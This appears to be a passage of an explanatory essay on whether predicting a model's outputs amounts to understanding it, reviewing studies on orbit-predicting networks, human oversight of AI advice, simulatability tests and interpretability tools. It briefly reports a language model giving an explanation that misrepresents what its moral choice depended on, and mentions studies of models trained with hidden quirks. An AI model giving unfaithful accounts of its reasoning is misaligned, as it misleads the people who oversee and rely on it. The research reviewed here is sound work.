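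Freeborn also trained neural networks on a few of Brahe's observations of Mars. (A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting many numbers until its outputs fit its examples.) One version fitted Mars's position in the sky directly to the date. It predicted positions well between the recorded dates, but nobody could have read the shape of the orbit from it. Another version had to find an ellipse and calculate the positions from that. Its ellipse had an eccentricity, or degree of flattening, of about 0.096, and its period was 687.05 days, close to the modern values of 0.093 and 687. Freeborn admits that he built much of Kepler's insight into this version from the start.

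His clearest example of a machine coming to understand something is a network that learned to add numbers in a system that returns to zero at 113, as a clock does at twelve. He trained it on 60% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got nearly all of these right and most of the others wrong, as if it had memorised a table. After much more training, it quite suddenly began getting nearly all of the others right too. By then, the structure of its answers showed that they depended on the total of the two numbers, as they should.

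Freeborn thinks such success is not typical. His "fractured understanding hypothesis" is that deep learning systems, which are neural networks with many layers, usually acquire real understanding but in fragments. They have a patchwork of rules that each work in some region of the data, instead of a few general principles. Training rewards accurate predictions, so once a patchwork predicts well, training does little to replace it with anything simpler. A small change in the input can then switch a system from one rule to another and abruptly change its behaviour. He does not think this fragmentation is inevitable. In the clock arithmetic, the training method penalised large numbers inside the network, which favoured a simpler solution.

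### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that could predict planets' orbits, as Kepler did, could also learn Newton's laws, which explain them. They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and trained a transformer, the type of network used in chatbots, to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions scored above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its average squared error one step ahead was about six thousand times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planet doesn't move.

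Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned Newton's mechanics would use it when learning something new from a few examples. They made 100 small data sets in which the right answer was a simple function of the planets' masses, positions and velocities, and briefly trained a copy of the network on each. The copies often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for very similar ones.

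They then trained the network further to predict the force of gravity on each planet. The correct law is

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. The network's forces for our own solar system were badly wrong. For a larger set of simulated systems, a program searched for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples, and none of them was Newton's. Three did not include distance at all, so according to them a planet would feel the same force if it were twice as far from the sun. When a simple program that knew the true masses, positions and velocities predicted the forces instead, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

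A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so nobody could work out the force on it from its positions alone. To make the test fair, Vafa and colleagues gave the network two correct forces from each test orbit, which left only the distance to account for. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the network again failed to find the law.

It is less clear that the network had "different laws" for different samples, as they suggest. If its forces followed no law, a search for the best formula might well find a different one for each sample. A small test on three language models from mid-2025 also gave mostly poor results, but those models are now several generations old, and the instructions did not identify the numbers as forces.

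The way Vafa and colleagues simulated the planets helps to explain the failure. They left out the pull of the planets on one another, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse. Kepler's geometry was enough for perfect predictions, so the network did not need to learn about forces.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that changes to the network's design made a great difference. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. It never learned this well, and distances are hard to calculate without it. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks ordinary coordinates, with some random noise during training. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. In Newton's mechanics, the last two positions are enough to predict the next, because they show where the planet is and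 how fast it is moving.

The network that could use only two positions represented the forces almost perfectly (0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The network that could use 100 positions represented them less well (about 0.9), but it represented the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly. It also predicted the orbits more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who judged the networks by their predictions would have preferred the one that had learned Kepler's geometry to the one that had learned Newton's forces.

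Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary for this kind of knowledge but not sufficient. They expect the network with the forces to do better in unfamiliar situations, though they did not test this. They also measured only whether they could read the forces from the network's internal state. As Freeborn points out in another case, a network may contain information it does not use.

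That case is the board game Othello, in which players trap and flip each other's discs. Other researchers trained a network on lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules, and it learned to predict legal moves. When they altered the part of its internal state that seemed to represent the board, its predictions changed to match the altered board. Freeborn concludes that it understood the state of the game. Vafa and colleagues are more doubtful. They trained a similar network to draw the board, and even when it drew the wrong one, the legal moves on that board were often also the legal moves on the real board. These findings are compatible if such networks keep track of only as much of the board as they need to predict legal moves. Questions about anything else, such as who is ahead, might then show how much they leave out.

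### Better predictions of the brain, less understanding

Freeborn asks whether the network itself understands. In science, it often matters more whether the people using a model come to understand anything. Chirimuuta (2020) studies this question in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, using de Regt and Dieks's criterion.

Her first case is the motor cortex, a part of the brain that helps control movement. Engineers record the activity of its neurons and use it to steer a robotic arm. For nearly thirty years they could do this with a simple model in which each neuron has a preferred direction. The neuron fires fastest when the person intends to move in that direction, and its rate falls off with the cosine of the angle between the intended and preferred directions. The model predicts the movement by adding up the preferred directions, giving more weight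 to neurons that fire faster. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires rapidly and one that prefers "left" fires moderately, we can see without calculating that the arm will move down and slightly to the left.

The model is wrong in several ways. For example, it assumes that the preferred directions are evenly spread, and they are not. Newer neural networks make no such assumptions, and they steer faster and more accurately. But even the people who build them can't say in words how the neurons' firing relates to the movement.

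Research on vision has followed the same pattern. In early models, a neuron adds up the light in some parts of a small region of the image and subtracts the light in others. These models predicted responses to dots and bars fairly well, but failed with photographs and films. Neural networks do much better. One was trained on recordings of the retina's responses to something like the "snow" on an untuned television, and then predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well.

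Chirimuuta concludes that in this field scientists must trade understanding against prediction. She thinks this would still be true if someone extracted the exact equation from a network, because the equation would have too many terms for anyone to foresee its consequences. Some neuroscientists have proposed redefining understanding as the ability to predict and control the brain. She rejects this because scientists learn from the networks what response to expect, but not why the brain computes one thing and not another.

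Scientists can use the networks to answer some what-if questions, such as how a neuron would have responded to a different picture. Chirimuuta leaves open whether this makes the networks explanations in Woodward's sense, because they don't show what the response depends on. But a scientist could learn some of what it depends on by brightening one patch of the picture at a time and noting how the predicted response changed, much as Deutsch's engineers could question their oracle. This might reveal a simple rule that holds for pictures of a certain kind. The scientist would then understand something, but only after doing more than reading off predictions.

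She also argues that understanding does not require truth, because the early models are false and yet provide more understanding than the networks. This conclusion does not follow if the early models are roughly true of a limited range of cases. A model that correctly describes how a neuron responds to dots and bars can help people understand those responses. If they think it also explains how the neuron responds to a film, they probably only feel that they understand the response to the film.

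### Does dependence come back in?

De Regt and Dieks require more than correct predictions. People must also be able to foresee a theory's consequences without calculating. Dennett and Wilkenfeld look for a short description, and Freeborn for predictions that still hold after changes that should not matter. A person who believes that barometers cause storms seems to meet all these requirements. The rule "low reading, storm likely" needs no calculation, and it compresses the weather records. With the probabilities used earlier, recording which of 1,000 days had storms takes about 890 bits, but only about 620 for someone who already has the barometer readings. The rule also works just as well if we move the barometer to another room. But this person would wrongly expect pushing the needle down to cause a storm.

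Each account can exclude the barometer believer, but only by considering what storms depend on. De Regt and Dieks can say that the belief is not an acceptable scientific theory, most obviously because it gets the causes wrong. Wilkenfeld can say that causal information is useful in this context. Freeborn can count pushing the needle among the changes that should not matter, but to do so we must already know that the needle has no effect on the weather. He also describes a stronger, causal kind of understanding, which requires correct predictions about interventions, but leaves it for others to develop.

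The view that understanding is the right kind of prediction is therefore plausible only if the right kind includes predictions about interventions, which brings it close to Woodward's theory. The barometer believer's rule is short and easy to use, but it leaves out the air pressure. These accounts still add something to Woodward's theory, because the clerk's table contains every answer he could ask for, but it is long, and the clerk can foresee nothing without looking it up.

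## Do people who can predict a model notice when it is wrong?

The clerk with the table of petrol prices can say what either station will charge, but he can't learn from the table whether a price is sensible. Someone who uses a computer's recommendations has to judge them as well as predict them. A person who can predict a model's outputs might also be quicker to see when one is wrong, and many designers of "interpretable" models, whose workings people can follow, have hoped so.

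In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested the idea in four pre-registered experiments with 3,800 people, putting their hypotheses on record before collecting the data.

### Pricing apartments with a model's help

In the first experiment, 1,250 people in the United States estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. They saw eight facts, or "features", about each apartment, including its floor area, its numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and its distance from the subway. About four-fifths of them also had the help of a model, which used either two of the features or all eight. Some saw a clear model, with the amount that each feature added to the price or took off it. Others saw a black box, which showed the features going in and the estimate coming out but not the calculation. The two-feature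 model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The researchers chose apartments for which the eight-feature model gave the same estimate, to the nearest $100,000, in every case but one. Any difference in how people behaved therefore came from how the screen presented the model, not from its accuracy.

After ten practice apartments, each person priced twelve more. They first guessed what the model would estimate, then saw its estimate, and then gave their own. The first guess measures how well people can predict the model's outputs, which researchers call "simulatability."

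People with the clear two-feature model predicted its output about 0.9 of a standard deviation better than the other groups did. The average error in guessing the model's output differed by $129,000 between the best and worst groups. Yet this hardly affected how well people priced the ten ordinary apartments, where the largest difference between groups with a model was $16,000, about 1% of the average price. People with the clear two-feature model followed their model's estimates no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did. Every group with a model did better than the people without one, but would have done better still by always copying the model's estimate.

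The last two apartments tested whether participants would notice a bad prediction. The researchers invented one of them, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature model gives 3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which appeared on the screen as $1.5 million. With one bathroom the estimate would have been $816,000, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000, even though they would leave very little room for anything else.

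People with a clear model were worse at catching this mistake, though Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected them to be better. Those with the clear two-feature model priced the apartment at $1.48 million on average, almost exactly the model's estimate. Across both clear models, people deviated about $37,000 less from the estimate than people with black boxes did. The effect was small, at 0.19 of a standard deviation, and whether the model was clear accounted for only about 0.9% of the variation in how far people deviated.

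The other test case was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the models estimated about $1.2 million and $1.1 million. The groups did not differ measurably in how far they moved from the model's estimate, but people with clear models ended up further from the true price. People with no model came closer to it than either group.

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, in case New York prices had confused participants. The pattern was the same, but the harm on the three-bathroom apartment was larger. People with clear models moved about $6,700 less from the model's estimate of $150,000, or 0.34 standard deviations. Clarity accounted for about 2.9% of the variation.

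These experiments don't show that predicting a model well makes people worse at correcting it. People with the clear eight-feature model were the worst at predicting their model, yet the harm from clarity did not differ reliably between the two-feature and eight-feature versions. The experiments also compare groups who saw different screens, so they don't establish that the individuals who predicted best corrected least.

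### Estimating first, and flagging odd cases

The researchers suspected two causes. People with a clear model may have overlooked the apartment's odd layout because they had more numbers in front of them. They may also have anchored, or stayed close to a number they had just seen. People could still see their guess of the model's prediction while giving their own price. For someone who had predicted the model well, that guess was near $1.5 million. People with a black box had tended to guess lower, because they wrongly assumed that the model would account for the odd layout.

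In the third experiment, 1,000 new people priced all twelve apartments before they heard about any model. They then saw a model's estimates and could revise their own. The screen showed their original price instead of a guess about the model. This time, people with clear models corrected the errors as much as people with black boxes.

This experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model. If *u*₁ is a person's first price, *u*₂ the revised price and *m* the model's estimate, the "weight of advice" is

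|*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|

Someone who starts at $1 million, sees an estimate of $1.5 million and settles on $1.3 million has a weight of 0.6. The group averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.64. The planned comparison, between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box, showed no significant difference. In the full results, people with clear models showed a slight overall tendency to move further towards the estimate.

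Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had first tried a version in which people saw how the model had priced earlier apartments, then gave an initial price for each new one before seeing the model's estimate. People with the clear two-feature model gave initial prices closer to its estimates. Apparently they had learned to count $350,000 for each bathroom and applied that rule themselves. This usually helped, because the model was more accurate than they were. But a person who has adopted a model's rule no longer has an independent opinion to check the model against.

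The fourth experiment, with 800 new people, used only the two-feature model and didn't ask them to guess its output. It included two odd apartments, the earlier one and another with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Half the participants saw a red message above each that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. Without the message, people with a clear model again corrected less. With it, people corrected more whether or not their model was clear, and the difference between these two groups disappeared for the first apartment. For the second, the difference was 0.16 of a standard deviation, which was not statistically significant.

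The table gives the harm from clarity for the 726-square-foot apartment, calculated from the published test statistics and the group sizes.

| Experiment | People | Procedure | How much less people corrected a clear model (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Guess the model's estimate, see it, give own price | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Same, with prices cut to a tenth | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | Price every apartment before meeting the model | 0.01 |
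| 4, no message | 397 | See the model's estimate, give own price | 0.37 |
| 4, with message | 403 | Same, with a message about the odd layout | 0.00 |

### Attention or understanding?

Attention seems to explain these differences better than understanding of the model does. The red message about bathrooms contained nothing about how the model worked, and pricing the apartments first taught people nothing about it either. Both procedures made people look harder at the apartment. The message also helped people with clear models catch up in making corrections, which it should not have done if they had corrected less because they misunderstood the model.

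The evidence isn't conclusive. The message also included a request to act on the odd layout, which some people may have taken as a hint to lower their price. The third experiment contained no hint, but it changed both the order of the steps and the number on the screen. The researchers also didn't record where people looked or what they were thinking. They counted someone as correcting the model if their price was far from its estimate, whatever the reason. General distrust of the model would produce the same result, though people with black boxes had not deviated more from the model's estimates on ordinary apartments.

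Attention can't fully explain how people catch errors, either. To correct the price of the three-bathroom apartment, a person has to know enough about the housing market to see that a third bathroom adds little value to a one-bedroom home. The formula on the screen shows that another bathroom would raise the model's *estimate* by $350,000. To judge that estimate, a person also has to ask how much another bathroom would raise the *price*, and someone could predict the estimate perfectly without thinking to ask this.

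The researchers designed the traps by looking at the formula and noticing that it greatly overvalued extra bathrooms, which would have been harder to discover from a black box. So knowing how a model works can help people find its errors. But the researchers were looking for errors, while the participants were trying to get through a list of apartments. Understanding a model seems to help people who have already decided to check it, but it seems to do little to prompt people to check in the first place.

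### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared predicting an AI with using its advice. Both main experiments used the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time.

The explanation for each of the AI's answers was either four photographs of meals that the AI classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. Everyone who saw explanations saw one kind for half the meals and the other kind for the rest.

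In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time, whether the explanations used photographs or lists. They knew the true fat content of every meal, so they could have scored about 75% by always predicting that the AI would be right. When the explanation contained a mistake, such as listing apples and beets as avocados and bacon, their scores fell to 40% with photographs and 41% with lists, worse than tossing a coin. They therefore did worst when a supervisor would most need to predict the AI's decision.

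In the second experiment, 102 other people judged the meals themselves without knowing the true fat content. Those with no AI were right 46% of the time. Recommendations without explanations raised this to 68%, and recommendations with explanations raised it to 74%, which was still no better than accepting everything the AI said. The kind of explanation made little difference when the AI was right, with people scoring 78% with the photographs and 81% with the lists. When the AI was wrong, they scored 63% with the photographs and only 48% with the lists.

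Prediction scores gave no reason to prefer either explanation, although one was much better at helping people resist bad advice. People's stated preferences were a worse guide because they favored the less helpful explanation. In the decision experiment, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and they also trusted it more.

Buçinca and colleagues also explain their results by attention. People have to study an explanation to predict an AI from it, but they can decide about a meal by just accepting the AI's recommendation. The researchers suspect that the lists took more effort to check, so people often didn't check them. They found some support for this when they asked 11 people to think aloud while judging meals, though that is too few people to settle it. Eight preferred the photographs, as most people had in the prediction experiment, perhaps because talking made them pay attention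 to the explanations.

The researchers repeated both main experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. But different people did the two tasks, so the experiments compare kinds of explanation and don't show whether someone who is good at predicting the AI is also good at catching its mistakes.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring both abilities in the same people. (XAI stands for "explainable AI".) In the pilot study, 42 people whose jobs involved making decisions predicted how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour. They could use a model and graphs showing how each factor, such as temperature or time of day, affected its predictions. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it made some implausible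 predictions, including higher demand in strong winds.

Participants practised on 16 cases, half of which the model got badly wrong, and saw the true figure each time. On new cases, without that feedback, their average error was 99 bicycles, compared with 121 for the model. They then answered multiple-choice questions, getting 48% right on how the model behaved (guessing would give 20%) and 33% right on where it made its largest errors (guessing would give 17%). On a scale where guessing scores 0% and a perfect score is 100%, they scored about 35% on the model's behaviour and 20% on its errors. The two sets of questions may not have been equally hard, and the averages don't show whether the same people did well on both.

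Unlike the people who priced apartments, these participants outperformed their model. They may have done better because they were paying closer attention, since the researchers had warned them that the model was imperfect and then showed them its mistakes one after another. Kruschel and colleagues ask whether the participants came to understand the model or just learned rules of thumb that worked for this task.

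Some people predict an algorithm well with the wrong idea of its aim. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski and colleagues (2026) report that only 11% of 1,250 people formed an idea of an algorithm's aim that largely or completely matched the real one. These people had average prediction scores of at least 90%. But another 8% scored 80% or more with an idea that matched the real aim poorly or not at all. People in this second group could hardly rely on their idea of the algorithm to work out where it would fail.

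Other recent experiments measure only whether people catch errors. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people tried to detect lies with a model's help. The paper scores both people and models by how often they rate a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true statement, so 0.5 is chance. A good model scored 0.90 by itself, but people who used it scored only 0.76. A nearly useless model scored 0.54, and people who used it scored 0.57, which was not significantly better.

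*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, had a more encouraging result. It compared cognitive forcing functions, which are prompts that make people stop and think before they accept an answer. People who received a prompt about assumptions made fewer mistakes than the other groups when judging whether the AI's output contained errors. Like the red message about bathrooms, the prompt seems to have helped by directing people's attention.

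The newer work doesn't contradict the older experiments, and the prompt's success fits the attention explanation well. Researchers have also become more careful about what they assume prediction measures. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) measures understanding by prediction scores but describes prediction as only one component of understanding. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites a review that treats users' trust, understanding and performance as related but not interchangeable.

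### From short tasks to trained operators

The apartment and meal experiments show that predicting an output and judging it are separable abilities, at least for lay people on short tasks. The clear two-feature model made people much better at predicting its outputs but no better at correcting its errors. Two kinds of explanation helped people predict the AI equally well, but one helped more than the other when the AI was wrong. The abilities may still be related, since a person who had no idea what a model took into account would probably struggle to say when to distrust it.

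It is much harder to say how trained operators would do. An estate agent would probably notice at once that a one-bedroom apartment had three bathrooms, even without a red message. Someone who used the same display every day might also stop finding its numbers distracting. But months of good recommendations could equally make an operator stop checking. Participants in these experiments had a few minutes to get used to a model, or a little over an hour in the bicycle study, so the results don't show which is more likely. In the writing study, people's familiarity with generative AI did not predict how well they judged its output, but using chatbots is very different from training on a particular system.

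The errors were also unusually easy to check, because everyone pricing the three-bathroom apartment could see its floor area and number of bedrooms. But an operator may receive a recommendation based on a faulty sensor or an out-of-date report, and nothing on the screen would reveal the error. To catch it, the operator would have to know where the system's information came from and how different information would have changed the recommendation.

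## Can outputs be predicted without learning about the system?

If a route-finding program usually recommends the quicker route, a taxi driver who has never seen the program can predict its recommendations by working out which route is quicker. Most of these predictions will be correct, which is good evidence that the driver understands the traffic but almost no evidence about whether the driver understands the program.

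We can calculate what this shortcut earns. Suppose there are only two routes, and the program picks the quicker one on a fraction *a* of evenings. The driver picks it on a fraction *q*, and the driver's mistakes are unrelated to the program's. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

If the program is right 90% of the time and the driver 95%, they are both right on 85.5% of evenings and both wrong on 0.5%, so they agree on 86%. A driver who is never wrong agrees with the program on 90% of evenings.

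In practice, mistakes tend to overlap, because the quicker route is harder to identify on some evenings than on others. Suppose the program is wrong on ten evenings in a hundred, and the driver is wrong on five of those ten and no others. They agree on 95 evenings. A second driver, who always knows the quicker route and has learned to predict half of the program's mistakes, would also agree with it on 95 evenings. The two drivers get the same score, although only the second has learned anything about the program.

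A tester could choose the evenings so that the program was wrong on half of them. A driver who always gave the right answer would then score only 50%, and one who foresaw half of the program's mistakes would score 75%. But a driver who happened to make half of the same mistakes would also score 75%. To tell these last two drivers apart, the tester also has to measure how well people predict the program before they learn anything about it.

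### Language models that do the task instead

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use language models, the programs behind chatbots, to make the predictions instead. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had four language models predict the outputs of classifiers, programs that sort things into categories. One classifier sorted short biographies by profession. Others sorted film reviews by whether they were positive, news stories by topic, or texts by the emotion they expressed.

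In each test, a language model predicted the classifier's answers for 20 texts. Depending on the condition, it first saw 20 other texts with the classifier's answers, an explanation of how the classifier worked, both, or neither. The researchers balanced the texts so that the classifier was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. A model that always gave the true answer would therefore score about 0.5.

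On several of the six data sets, language models scored above 0.7 when given only the task and the names of the categories, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's answers. To score 0.7, a language model must match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, even if it matches every correct answer. The models could not have learned about those mistakes from the test, so they must already have tended to make many of the same ones. For instance, a biography that mentions both hospitals and surgery might lead any reader of text to guess the same wrong profession.

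Explanations added little. For three of the four language models, the most helpful kind usually raised scores by one to three points out of a hundred. The fourth did worse with explanations than without. The content of the explanations also mattered less than one would expect. In a test on classifying dentists, physicians and surgeons, two methods both averaged 0.712, though one linked the dentist label to words such as "teeth" and "D.D.S." and the other showed only that "Scholarship" and "Professor" counted against it.

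IMDB film reviews gave the clearest evidence of the shortcut, in which the language models labelled the text themselves instead of predicting the classifier's answer. Given only the category names, every model matched the true label over 90% of the time but matched the classifier only about half the time. Explicitly telling one of the models to reproduce the classifier's answer, even where its own answer differed, generally lowered its scores.

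Poché and colleagues add that this does not prove the models ignored the explanations. Explanations helped most when the task was hard, such as telling anger from annoyance, which suggests that models use them when they can't easily find the answer without them. The language models were fairly small and did not reason before answering, so stronger models might follow the instructions better.

### Explanations that give the answer away

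Hiding the names of the categories is one way to block the shortcut. If the possible answers are "Class_0" and "Class_1", a language model can't choose between them just by recognising a surgeon's biography. It also has to infer what the labels mean from the examples and explanations.

An explanation can also raise the prediction score by revealing the answer, or the key to it, without describing how the system works. This problem is called label leakage. Poché and colleagues demonstrated it with a deliberately useless explanation. Instead of listing the features that the classifier associates with Class_0, as a real method would, it gave only the category's name, "surgeon". From this, a language model could learn what the label means but not how the classifier decides who is a surgeon.

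With the names hidden, the useless explanation scored 0.022 higher than the best of the six real methods of the same type and 0.138 higher than no explanation. With the names visible, it scored only 0.002 higher than no explanation, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers tested only one language model and did not include other types of explanation, such as written reasons. Still, the comparison shows that ranking explanations by prediction score can put a useless one first. Removing the category names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because words like "scalpel" would also reveal the category.

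### A task that people cannot do

Another way to block the shortcut is to choose a task that the predictors are bad at. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used two programs that tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People judge about 60% of such reviews correctly, while the programs scored 88% and 90%. By the formula above, someone who judged the reviews for themselves would agree with either program about 58% of the time, not much better than chance.

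Participants practised on 20 reviews. For each one, they guessed the program's verdict, saw the answer, and could then edit the review to try to change the verdict while the program's confidence updated on the screen. Some participants also saw highlighting that showed which words the program relied on. After every two practice reviews, participants did the same with a test review, for a total of ten. The test reviews had no highlighting because it could have given away the answer.

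None of the explanations clearly helped people predict. For the simpler program, which adds up a weight for each word, people who had seen the weights predicted 54.5% of verdicts correctly, compared with 53.1% for those who had not. But when they edited reviews, the people who had seen the weights lowered the program's confidence in its verdict by more, an average of 8.9 percentage points compared with 5.9. They reversed the verdict only slightly more often, in 16% of reviews compared with 15%. Popular kinds of highlighting did not help people manipulate the second program, a neural network called BERT. A list of telling words taken from a simple program that imitated BERT did help.

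Arora and colleagues suggest that a person may learn a few of the associations a program uses without knowing how they all combine. Someone who knows that "my family" makes the program more likely to label a review fake can cut those words, but may still be unable to predict the label for a review with a hundred other words. If that is right, these participants had learned a little about what the label depended on, but the prediction test was not sensitive enough to detect it.

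### From one explained answer to the next

Most of the newer studies measure counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an observer who has seen an explanation of one output can predict the output on a changed input. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?". A judge saw a language model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without the model's explanation of its original answer and then with it.

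When the judges were language models, the explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. The judges could decline to guess, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer, and in one typical condition most of the weaker judge's gain came from guessing more often. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, while the share of questions it guessed on rose from 57% to 91%. On the questions where it did guess, its accuracy rose only from 84% to 88%.

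Hong and Roth also tested 28 people, who had to guess every time. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The explanations therefore raised people's confidence in their predictions far more than their accuracy. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of an explanation that was persuasive but did not determine the model's next answer.

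(The paper is inconsistent about what these people saw. The main text implies that the explanation was for the original answer, but the participants' instructions describe it as being for the follow-up question. In that case it could have leaked the answer, which would make a gain of two points even less impressive.)

People could answer some of the follow-up questions without any insight into the system. Where only a word like "all" had changed to "some", they predicted 82% of answers correctly without an explanation, and several wrote that they had just expected the same answer again. This shortcut works whenever most changes to a question don't affect the answer.

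*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) took its changed inputs from real records. For example, a language model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for another patient who differed in at most two respects, such as age and type of chest pain. The study covered 18 models, including several leading ones from the start of 2026, and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and moral dilemmas.

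Without explanations, the predictions were right 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the model. Explanations added between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Since a predictor who is already right 75% of the time can gain at most 25 points, Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

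For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%. That is 9.55 of a possible 27.5 percentage points, a normalised gain of about 35%. Across the 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

To test whether this gain depended on information about the particular model or whether any sensible explanation would do, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude instead of GPT-5. The normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and by 1.7 to 3.0 points for the other families. The models' own explanations were reliably better, but another model's explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

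Mayne and colleagues emphasise the part that only a model's own explanation supplies, and take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The part that other models' explanations also supply is harder to interpret. It could be general medical information that helps predictors do the task. It could also be information about the model being predicted, because if two models both rely heavily on chest pain, an explanation from one is partly true of the other. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

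Some explanations made predictions worse. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, explaining that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who believed the explanation would have expected it to go straight on again. The swap also revealed what the explanation had left out, since the choice evidently depended on whether men or women would die.

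### Explanations that supply the facts

Later in the year, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reported some of the largest gains in prediction accuracy. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and a stronger model predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The stronger model predicted the exact answer 18 to 24 percentage points more often when it saw the step-by-step reasoning a small model had written before answering. Justifications written after the answer added only 3 to 4 points. For one of the small models, quoting the sentence that had most influenced its answer added 17 points, compared with 4 for a random sentence from the passage.

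These gains probably owe a lot to facts about the passage. Hong and Roth state that the predictor could see the passage, but the instructions they print for it include only the questions, the first answer and the explanation. In one of their examples, the follow-up question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the predictor answered 1890. After reading in the explanation that the passage mentions no such office, only an Office of Western Medicine founded in 1263, it correctly predicted that the model would call the question unanswerable. That explanation nearly answers the follow-up question, so it would have been just as helpful for answering the question as for predicting the model.

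Swapping explanations between models supports this reading. One model's step-by-step reasoning added 24 points when the predictor used it to predict that model, and 18 points on average when the predictor used it to predict the other two. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, and a smaller part from information specific to the model.

### Changing one factor and running the system again

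*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest to testing knowledge of what an output depends on. It starts from odd behaviour that language models show in ordinary use. For example, Google's Gemma 3 described a short function that picks a random number using two inputs named "max" and "min". Gemma said that the inputs 10 and 2 would give numbers from 2 to 9, but they give numbers from 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. The mistake depended on the input names, since Gemma made it only once in 30 attempts when an automated investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else.

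The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the rate by 15 or less. Half the claims in the test were true. The false ones were hard to spot because the investigator had thought each one promising enough to try. The researchers also removed edits that changed several things at once, much as Woodward's conditions on an intervention require.

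A strong language model then judged how likely each claim was to be true, either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools that read the target model's internal activity and describe it in words or as a list of concepts. None of the tools helped the predictor tell true claims from false ones. Across a range of settings with Gemma, the tools changed how often it rated a random true claim above a random false one by between −0.012 and +0.004. Predictors from two other companies gave the same result, as did a second target model.

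The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but not the connection between them. Among the claims where the edit had changed the behaviour, one tool's output explicitly linked cause and effect for only 0.6%. The predictor therefore had to guess whether changing the feature would change the behaviour.

The same tools have done well in tests where researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and then look for it. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because the quirk shows up inside the model as something out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of ordinary behaviour is already in the conversation, so researchers learn nothing new by finding it represented in the model.

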